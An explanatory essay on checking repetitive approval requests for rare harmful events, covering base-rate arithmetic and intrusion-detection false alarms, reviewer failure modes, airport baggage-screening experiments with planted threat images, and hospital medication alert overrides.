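# Automating routine approvals where rare harmful events hide

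## Approval streams, base rates and rare harm

Many organisations require someone to approve small, repetitive actions before they happen. An airport screener clears a suitcase, a bank releases a payment, a programmer lets an AI agent run a command. An approval stream is a continuing series of similar requests, each of which a person or a program must let through or stop. Nearly all of the requests are harmless. The check exists to catch the few that could do serious damage, which are hard to find because they are rare. Because the requests are so alike, the work is cheap to automate, and organisations tend to automate it early.

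Suppose a company's computers need approval to connect to any outside address. Security engineers call this outbound traffic egress. On a working day, staff and their software make 5,000 requests, such as a laptop fetching an update, the accounts program contacting a bank, or a developer's script downloading a library. About once a month, one comes from an intruder copying the customer database to a rented server. To a reviewer, it looks much like the nightly backup, which is an encrypted upload to a storage provider. A reviewer who checked all 5,000 requests in eight hours would have just under six seconds for each.

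### Measuring a check

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all requests that are harmful. With twenty working days in the month, the company's base rate is one in 100,000. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the check flags or blocks. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

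The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern mistaken alarms, but the first is the share of harmless items that are flagged and the second is the share of alarms that are correct. Security staff who complain of "99% false positives" usually mean that 99 of every 100 alarms in their queue are false, which is a precision of 1%. The tool that raised those alarms may still have a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, or one harmless item in a thousand.

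Precision also depends on the base rate, even when a program's false alarm and miss rates stay the same. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, give the example of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It detects 94% of clots and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. If half the scans contain a clot, about 95% of its alarms are right. In a hospital where 3% do, about 37% of the same software's alarms are right.

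The relation takes a few lines to derive. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, and take *N* requests. Of these, *bN* are harmful, and the check flags *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the check flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the harmful flagged requests divided by all flagged requests, and *N* cancels:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

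This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm. Written as odds, it is easier to reason with:

real alarms per false alarm = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*d* / *f*]

The first bracket is the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in the stream. The second is the factor by which a flag raises that ratio. If the company installs a program that catches 90% of thefts and flags 1% of harmless requests, that factor is 90, but the program flags about fifty requests a day, or a thousand a month, and only roughly one in 1,100 of them is a theft.

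### Axelsson's calculation

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson applied this rule to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He developed the argument in a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging what an alarm means without considering how rarely the event it warns of occurs.

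He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. About 20 records in a million belong to intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%. The table applies the formula to those figures for a perfect detector and for one that catches 70% of intrusion records.

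| False alarm rate | False alarms a day, in records | Precision if *d* = 100% | Precision if *d* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 67% | 58% |

A detector that never misses but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless records therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms and only 20 real ones. Axelsson groups the records in tens and counts 100 false alarms and two real ones, which gives the same precision. Real alarms outnumber false ones only when the false alarm rate is much lower, such as one in 100,000.

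The figures vary enormously between rows but little between columns, which is why Axelsson called false alarms the limiting factor. Raising the detection rate from 70% to its maximum of 100% improves the odds that an alarm is real by a factor of only 1.4, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold improves them tenfold. Half of all alarms are real when the false alarm rate is about the base rate times the detection rate, which is a very small number for rare harm. When Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few of the best came close, though he thought the tests might overstate their performance.

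He also calculated the chance that a record is harmless when no alarm goes off, which is close to 100% however well or badly the detector works. A broken detector that never raises an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly, and so would an official who approved everything without looking. In a stream like this, a long history of correct approvals is therefore almost no evidence that anyone is checking.

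Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured some of the rates that Axelsson had to guess. Their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studies the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day on average, depending on the period. From December 2020 to July 2022 it raised 14.4 million alerts, of which 1,114, or about 0.01%, belonged to attacks that succeeded. That percentage is the monitor's precision if only successful attacks count as harm. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and counting those as harmful too raises the precision to at least 27%.

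Most of the rest were triggered by legitimate activity. Yang and colleagues traced 49% to benign triggers, activity that matched the rule but had a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own security scans. They could not explain 24%. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, analysts also attributed most of their false alarms to legitimate behaviour that looks like an attack. Better pattern-matching does not remove these alarms, because someone has to know the local context, such as that the large upload on Thursday nights is the finance department's archive.

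### The assumptions that matter

Two of Axelsson's simplifications affect how far his result applies to other streams. One is that he judges each record, or each block of ten, separately. The averages in the table hold even if records are related, but someone reviewing the alarms can consider several together, and related alarms can be far more informative that way.

In the Illinois data, 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts tied to successful attacks came from a single incident in November 2021, when an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. All but one of those 1,101 alerts concerned that server, and they arrived within three and a half hours. Machines there averaged 0.14 alerts in four hours. If an analyst had picked alerts at random, only about one in 13,000 would have been tied to a successful attack, but sorting them by machine would have revealed one server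 with far more alerts than the rest.

Combining different kinds of evidence can help even more. Suppose two rules each catch every intrusion and flag one harmless record in 1,000. At Axelsson's base rate, each rule alone has a precision of 2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both rules would flag the same harmless record once in a million, and requiring both flags would raise precision to 95%. The gain is smaller in practice because mistakes are usually related, as when one misconfigured machine sets off both rules.

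Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this approach on eight sets of alerts. Their method gives an alert a higher score if, for example, many alerts or many different kinds of alert occur on the same machine within a short time. On average, a randomly chosen real alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone. However, most of the data came from test networks, and a ranking that is good on average can still leave many false alarms near the top of the list when attacks are very rare.

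Looking for clusters of alerts also works only if the intruder does something that sets off many of them. In the November 2021 case, no alert went off before or during the break-in, and the cluster began when the attacker used the captured server to scan other machines. A thief who makes a single inconspicuous upload produces no cluster, so Axelsson's base-rate calculation applies in full.

Axelsson also simplified how people respond to alarms. His site had one security officer, who probably had other duties and could respond to only a few alarms. He assumed that an officer would stop taking alarms seriously if half of them were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested to him that the true threshold was, if anything, below 50%.

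The limit changes when a program blocks whatever it flags without an officer's review. The program does not get tired, and a thousand false alarms a day may be bearable if each causes only a short delay, though those delays fall on people with legitimate requests. The Illinois centre introduced a router that automatically blocked the sources of certain alerts, and it handled 45% of the alerts in the later period. According to Yang and colleagues' figures, about two in five of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. That still left about 13,800 alerts a day for the centre's team of nine.

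An overworked officer can also narrow the rule, for example by adding an exception for a backup program that keeps setting off the alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) followed such exceptions through nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions on 1,642 occasions and withdrew them on 304, and an estimated 87% were still in force three years later. Among exceptions that depended on a file's location or name, 64% were open to any attacker who picked a suitable filename. Each exception made sense when someone wrote it, but together they lower the false alarm rate, which the officer sees every day, and can raise the miss rate, which nobody sees until a theft is discovered.

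### Four ways a reviewer can fail

So far we have treated the detection rate as fixed, but it varies when the reviewer is a person. Researchers have named four separate patterns in which it falls. These are often confused, partly because all four end with someone approving something that should have been stopped.

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) concluded from 29 publications, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, that it occurs mainly because people demand stronger evidence before calling anything a target. For example, the company's reviewer hesitates over an upload to an unfamiliar server but approves it, though she would have stopped it if half of all requests had been thefts.

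Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after many have been false or irrelevant. For example, a reviewer's software warns her about every upload larger than a gigabyte. The last two hundred were backups, so she closes the next warning unread. Physical alarms have the same problem. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

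Detection also tends to fall the longer someone monitors, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A reviewer who notices at nine o'clock that a destination is one letter away from the storage provider's real address may miss it at half past ten. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the laboratory work to Norman Mackworth in 1948, who found that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still dispute whether tired observers see less well, become more reluctant to report or look away.

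Automation complacency occurs when a person relies on a machine that is usually right and checks less carefully. For example, after a new program has marked requests green or red for months without a visible mistake, a reviewer might approve a green upload without opening the details. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Operators are also more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring the tendency.

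These patterns have different causes: rarity, a history of false warnings, time on task and trust in a machine. A rest break therefore does little for a reviewer who has learned that the warnings are worthless. In practice, though, the patterns are hard to separate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people searching for letters on a screen whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The definitions also overlap. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of the field, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) count a fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift as one sign of alert fatigue, but a psychologist might well call it a vigilance decrement.

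### Where the person stands

A human reviewer can hold one of three positions in a stream, and which failures matter most depends on the position.

A person who reviews every request can stop the theft before any data leaves, and no program filters what she sees. But she has six seconds per request, and only one request in 100,000 is harmful. These conditions strongly favor the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often, and the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting targets over time.

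A filter is an automatic first stage that passes most requests and sends the rest to a person for closer review. With the program described earlier, the reviewer has fifty requests a day and more than nine minutes for each, and a request she reads is about ninety times as likely to be a theft as when she read everything. But she never sees the thefts that the filter passes, so the overall detection rate is the filter's rate multiplied by hers. If the filter catches 90% of thefts and she recognises 80% of those it sends her, the company catches 72%. That is an improvement only if she caught less than 72% when she read every request. She also faces new risks of fatigue, since only about one in 1,100 flagged requests is a theft, and of complacency about the requests the filter passed.

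An auditor who reviews requests after approval can't prevent a theft, but she can limit the damage, find the route the thief used and close it. Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. If she samples 1,000 of the month's 100,000 requests, she has a one in a hundred chance of drawing the theft. Auditors therefore usually need a lead from another source. Yang and colleagues could compare eleven successful attacks with the alert records. The network alerts could not detect four of them, including thefts of login details and meeting notes, and the centre learned of those four from account owners or from other people and tools. Where the reports gave dates, investigating an attack took 53 days on average.

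When a company moves its reviewer from the first of these positions to another, or replaces her with a program, it cannot tell from its approval log what it has lost. A reviewer who studied every request and one who approved them all without reading would leave almost identical logs, both more than 99.99% correct. To find out whether automation removed a working check or one that had already stopped working, the company would have to know how many thefts she was still catching just before the change.

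## Airport baggage screening: how often people miss rare items

Baggage screening is one of the few approval streams in which researchers have measured how much human reviewers catch. A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and either clears it or stops it for a search. Weapons are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite an announcement by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, that its officers stopped 5,028 firearms in the first nine months of 2024, or about eighteen a day nationwide. The TSA cannot count the weapons its officers missed, so researchers study misses by hiding targets themselves.

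### Misses at different prevalence levels

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, in 2005. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rayed bags, for a target. They pressed one of two keys to report whether they had found one, and then learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

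Psychologists have since found this low-prevalence effect in many other tasks, including searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in bags and cancers in mammograms (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). When targets appear in 10% of pictures or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to Peltier and Becker (2017, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*).

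Most of these volunteers were students, who faced no real consequences for missing a hammer. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues therefore tested newly trained TSA officers in 2013. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were scarce in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The officers detected a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and they kept some of that improvement in the fifth.

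Practice might explain part of the improvement, since the weapon-rich set came late. But Chen and Howe (2016), summarising the experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the officers also became more willing to call something a weapon, which practice alone would not obviously cause. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the effect. Training people to recognise weapons does not seem to keep them from missing rare ones.

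Caruso and colleagues also point out that very few researchers have tested targets that appear in less than 1% of pictures. In most of the experiments they combined, targets appeared in 2% to 5%. Lower rates are impractical to test because, at a prevalence of one in 1,000, a volunteer has to search 20,000 pictures to see twenty targets.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags each. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

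Detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Frequency alone accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. These results come from a phone game, whose players may have failed to recognise some rare items because they had hardly ever seen them, but real screeners have the same difficulty with bombs. The frequency of each kind of item also matters separately, so a player who keeps finding water bottles and scissors can still be very poor at finding dynamite.

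### Why people miss rare items

A screener searching a bag looks at an object, judges whether it is a weapon, and if it is not, either looks at another object or clears the bag. The rarity of weapons can affect where she looks, how she judges what she sees, and when she stops.

A baggage screener cannot examine every bag indefinitely, so she has a rough limit, which psychologists call the quitting threshold, on how long she keeps searching when she has found nothing. After she has cleared hundreds of harmless bags, this limit gradually falls, and she begins to clear bags before she has looked everywhere a weapon might be. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), reports eye-tracking evidence that supports this account, with people looking at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare.

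A screener may also look directly at a weapon and not report it. For example, an X-ray may show a dark, L-shaped object that could be a pistol or part of a hair dryer. When almost no bags hold a pistol, the object is much more likely to be a hair dryer, so she demands stronger evidence before she calls it a weapon. That would be sensible if missing a pistol did no more harm than an unnecessary search. Researchers call the amount of evidence she demands her decision criterion.

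The remaining explanation is that people's attention goes first to shapes and colours that resemble what they expect to find. Psychologists call this guidance. If a screener often finds knives, thin bright blades attract her attention early. If she has never found a detonator at work, the sight of one does little to attract her attention, and she may finish the search without having looked at it.

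Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether haste alone could explain why people miss rare targets by making targets very common (summary quoted in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms, as the criterion account predicts, but their "yes" answers did not become faster. If people missed rare targets only because they had got into the habit of pressing "no", then a habit of pressing "yes" should have sped up those answers.

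### Hasty answers

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses happen because people press the wrong key. Twenty young adults searched 1,400 pictures for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Before each set of pictures, they were told how often a tool would appear, and they were warned not to answer "absent" automatically. Half could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

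Their results are also useful for separating two quantities that a miss rate mixes together. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless items. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant she is to say "target". Both come from the hit rate *H*, which is the detection rate in this kind of experiment, and the false alarm rate *F*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

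*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is zero and *z*(84%) is about one. The table shows the results of both formulas for the average rates of the group without a correction key.

| Prevalence | Misses, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | *d*′ | *c* | Misses with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
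| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Misses tripled as tools became rarer, but false alarms fell by more than 90% and sensitivity stayed the same. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons and also found that the criterion was stricter when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The shifts tended to be larger in smaller experiments, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

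These formulas cannot show why someone answers "absent" too often, because doubt about what they saw and a habit of pressing one key both reduce hits and false alarms. The correction key helps separate the two causes. People who had it missed 10% of tools at the lowest prevalence, compared with 31% in the group without it, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically detectable. Before making corrections, they had missed 27%, close to the other group's rate. They had evidently noticed many of the tools just after answering "absent".

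Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They had people search realistic simulated X-ray bags, where objects overlap and are harder to identify. People could correct their answers, but they still missed targets more often when the targets were rare. Peltier and Becker could not reproduce the benefit of the correction key either. They add that Mitroff himself later reported a strong low-prevalence effect in the *Airport Scanner* data.

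Hasty answers therefore explain a good share of misses in quick, easy searches but much less in difficult ones. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took under three seconds a picture on average. Airport screeners take about three to five seconds a bag, so letting them call back the last bag is still worthwhile, though it cannot help if they never noticed the weapon.

### Threat image projection

Many airports already use threat image projection (TIP), which plants fictitious weapons among real bags, and many countries require it. The system stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs, and occasionally merges one with the image of a passenger's bag. The screener judges the combined image as she would any other. If she reports the weapon, the system counts a hit and shows a message that the weapon was fictitious. If she clears the bag, the system counts a miss.

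These planted test items make weapons seem less rare, give screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide, and measure each screener's hit rate on planted weapons. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

The hit rate is useful only if the planted images look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from a European airport. After adjusting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the weapon was somewhere no attacker would hide it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. Only 8% of images of weapons in bags looked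 unrealistic, compared with 65% of images of weapons among loose items in a tray.

Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real weapons they would find, since planted images that look odd are easier to spot. Screeners may even learn to look for the oddities. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, because people who detect more planted weapons also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

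Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, from undercover tests in which testers tried to get past US checkpoints. These tests involve more than reading X-rays, so the result does not contradict the European figure. But an 88% detection rate on stored images does not mean that 88% of determined attackers would fail.

Outsiders can check little of this for the United States because TIP performance data there are secret. The authorities have not always had complete data either. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, charts the percentage of airports that did not report TIP data for fiscal years 2009 to 2014.

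### Do planted items improve detection?

Planted items can be used to measure screeners' performance and to make screeners better at finding real weapons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the second use in four experiments with students, reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls. Each student searched a control block of 250 pictures without feedback, and 10% of the pictures contained a T. Each also searched a block with another 250 pictures of the same kind plus 50 extra ones. For about half the students, the extras all contained a T and were scattered through the block. After each extra, a red circle marked the T for three seconds. The other students saw their 50 extras together in the middle of the block. Half of those extras contained a T, and the students also got feedback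 on them.

Becker and colleagues scored only the 250 real pictures. Students found more of the real Ts when the block included extras, and the scattered version worked about as well as the concentrated one. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. With extras, students also took about 3.0 seconds to answer "absent" instead of 2.8, which suggests they searched a little more thoroughly.

The scattered block had a large number of planted Ts, 50 alongside 25 real ones, so a T appeared in a quarter of all pictures. In a stream where one item in 100,000 is harmful, planting two items for every harmful one would still leave targets extremely rare. A later section covers how many to plant in a working system.

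The second experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to other targets. 160 students had to report either a T or an O, and each letter appeared in 10% of the 150 real pictures. Becker and colleagues again added 50 planted pictures but varied the mix of letters in them. When all 50 contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Students still improved slightly at finding a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted pictures.

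Planting only one kind of target also makes the other kinds a smaller share of the pictures. If all the planted items are Ts, a T appears in almost a third of all pictures and an O in 7.5%, down from 10%. The students' detection of the letter that wasn't planted did not fall reliably, but the result gives no evidence that practising on pistols makes a screener more alert to other items.

Eye movements explain why the benefit is so narrow. In the third experiment, 32 students searched larger pictures while a camera tracked their eyes, and one of the two letters appeared in four-fifths of the planted items. Planting items raised hits on real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, removing about a quarter of the misses. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that Becker and colleagues had planted more often. The share of target-containing pictures in which they never looked at the target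 fell from 17.8% without planted items to 12.5% with them. Students did not inspect more objects before answering "absent", and they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

This supports the idea that weaker guidance is one cause of misses. It does not rule out early quitting, because students took longer to answer "absent" in the other three experiments. Becker and colleagues also could not measure the criterion well, because their students almost never raised a false alarm.

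In the fourth experiment, some of the 81 students received no feedback. Hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4% across both groups, and planted items still helped people find the more frequently planted letter without feedback. The main benefit therefore seems to come from making a target appear common. Students with feedback did about seven percentage points better overall, but the difference was not reliably larger in the block with planted items than in the control block, where neither group received feedback. Some of it may reflect which students happened to be in each group.

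Becker and colleagues still recommend giving feedback on planted items, especially missed ones. This is compatible with Caruso and colleagues' finding that the low-prevalence effect is larger in experiments that tell people after every picture whether they were right. When nearly all items are harmless, feedback on every item mostly confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing. Limiting feedback to planted items instead keeps reminding people that targets exist.

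### A comparison with a second reader

Planted items take up time that reviewers could spend on something else. Chen and Howe compared them with a realistic alternative, the double reading of mammograms in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each image and a third decides when they disagree. In the scheme with planted items, each image had only one initial reader. Each reader therefore had half as many real images and spent the time saved on "catch trials", planted images that always contained a target, with feedback. In the experiments, real targets appeared in 4% of the test images, and the catch trials raised the overall share of images with targets to 44%.

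The volunteers, mostly students, first searched for faint letters on a noisy background. Catch trials probably increased both hits and false alarms, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours and were hard to tell from the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

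Chen and Howe's test was harder than Becker and colleagues' in two ways. Planted items had to help more than a second reader, whereas Becker and colleagues compared them with no help. The targets were also easier to confuse with harmless items. People searching for a clear T can become more willing to say "target" without making many mistakes, but if the targets are blurred discs, the same willingness produces false alarms. When harm is rare, tripling the false alarm rate cuts precision to little more than a third of what it was. However, Chen and Howe had only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, and no radiologists.

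Earlier work points to the same trade-off. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags in which weapons were common and people received feedback. Misses of the rare weapons fell to the level seen when half of all bags held one, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. In later experiments by Wolfe and others, similar bursts improved the sensitivity of cervical cancer screeners and of the new TSA officers. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen items.

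Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at working airports that had adopted TIP compared with airports that had not, and screeners said that TIP made the job more engaging. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because airports that adopt TIP may also differ in training or staffing, but it agrees with the laboratory results.

### Remedies that failed

Researchers have tried many other ways to reduce misses of rare targets. The table combines results that Becker and colleagues, Chen and Howe, and Peltier and Becker summarise.

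| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing people which parts of a picture they had not looked at | They did not search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets |
| Filming people while they searched | They found more targets overall, but rarity had the same effect |
| Showing half the objects first and the rest a moment later | No improvement |
| Making people wait or slow down before answering | It can prevent hasty answers in easy searches but does not reduce misses in difficult ones |
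| Adding a second searcher | Experiments disagree; in one, people tended to miss the same targets |
| Often showing a different kind of target | Frequent water bottles did not help people find a rare gun |
| Telling people falsely that they had missed targets | More hits, but also more false alarms |

In a more promising method, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the object that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was there, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But with this method, people pick an object from every bag, including the harmless ones. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back, and people who could find the suspicious object were still reluctant to call it a weapon.

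Rewards help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When rewards and frequency favoured different targets, however, frequency had the stronger influence. An employer would also have to decide what to reward, since a bonus for every weapon found would almost never be paid.

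Peltier and Becker suggest choosing better searchers instead of trying to change them. They gave 141 students short tests and found that five measures, including visual memory, control of attention and introversion, together accounted for more than half the variation in how well the students found rare targets. The best single predictor was how well they found common targets, with a correlation of 0.67. An employer could measure this with a few dozen images instead of thousands. However, none of the students was a working screener, and even a good searcher may become worse as targets become rarer.

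### Weapons that nobody has planted

An airport can plant only weapons that someone has thought of. If the benefit depends on resemblance, planted pistols and knives should help screeners find real pistols and knives, but help much less with finding an explosive in an unfamiliar container. Likewise, a high TIP score is evidence of how well a screener finds the kinds of weapons in the image library. An attacker who knows roughly what the library contains has a reason to bring something else.

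Researchers don't yet know how narrow the benefit is in practice. Becker and colleagues deliberately chose letters that shared no features, while real weapons often share metal parts, wires or sharp edges. In the 2007 experiment with bursts, the bursts helped even though the planted guns and knives were different examples from the ones people later had to find. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of weapons might make people more alert to weapons as a category, but nobody has yet shown that this extends to a kind of weapon the set leaves out.

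Arthur Kramer and his colleagues at the University of Illinois trained 16 young adults to find knives in X-rayed luggage. The volunteers became more efficient, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives.

An alternative is to teach people what belongs in a bag. In the four experiments of *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021), novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item rather than weapons. They could then search simulated bags effectively by ignoring the items they recognised and examining the rest. This method does not require predicting what weapons will be used, but it should work less well against a weapon built into an ordinary object, such as a laptop. Attackers have good reason to disguise weapons this way, just as a data thief has reason to make an upload look like the nightly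 backup.

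## Hospital medication alerts: how repeated warnings lose their effect

Unlike airport screeners, who search for weapons themselves, hospital clinicians decide whether to act on warnings from software that checks prescriptions for mistakes. The software records every response, so researchers have been able to study how people treat millions of warnings, most of which need no action.

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record. It may check for an allergy, another drug that interacts with the new one, weak kidneys or an unusual dose. If it finds a problem, a warning appears before the order goes through. A warning called a hard stop blocks the order, while a soft stop lets the doctor cancel the order, change it or override the warning, often by picking a reason such as "will monitor" from a menu.

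At two Saudi hospitals studied in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, software raised 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed drugs. For inpatients, it raised more than three alerts per drug ordered. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts.

### What an override rate means

The Saudi figure is high but not extraordinary. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 80% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

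Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor would be right to dismiss about 13 in every 14 of them. The study selected drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may well be higher.

Reviewers usually judge a sample of overrides against clinical guidelines to separate justified ones from mistaken ones. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected 23 studies of overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In one of them, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians treating outpatients overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidneys. Reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney overrides.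 Clinicians who override an allergy alert often know that the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction.

Reviewers also differ widely on how often overrides are appropriate. Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of interaction alert overrides appropriate, whereas Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68% appropriate in primary care over the same three years. Differences in the reviewers' standards and in which alerts each organisation had switched on probably explain some of this gap.

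A clinician may wrongly override an alert for reasons other than alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that fatigue should lead people to override every kind of alert at similar rates. A clinician who wrongly dismisses drug interaction alerts but responds to others may be underestimating the risk of interactions, perhaps because the warnings are unclear. Showing her fewer warnings would not correct this and might remove one she needed. Ray and colleagues examined 22 reviews of alert research and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. They suggest looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, but have not yet tested this measure.

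Some alerts are badly timed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify the drugs a patient takes at home. It appears if a doctor starts the task before the pharmacist has finished an earlier part. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

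### Overload or learning

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is overload, where clinicians receive too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is that clinicians learn to ignore a particular alert because it rarely gives them new information. Reducing the total number of alerts should help with overload, but the hospital needs to fix or remove an alert that clinicians have learned to ignore.

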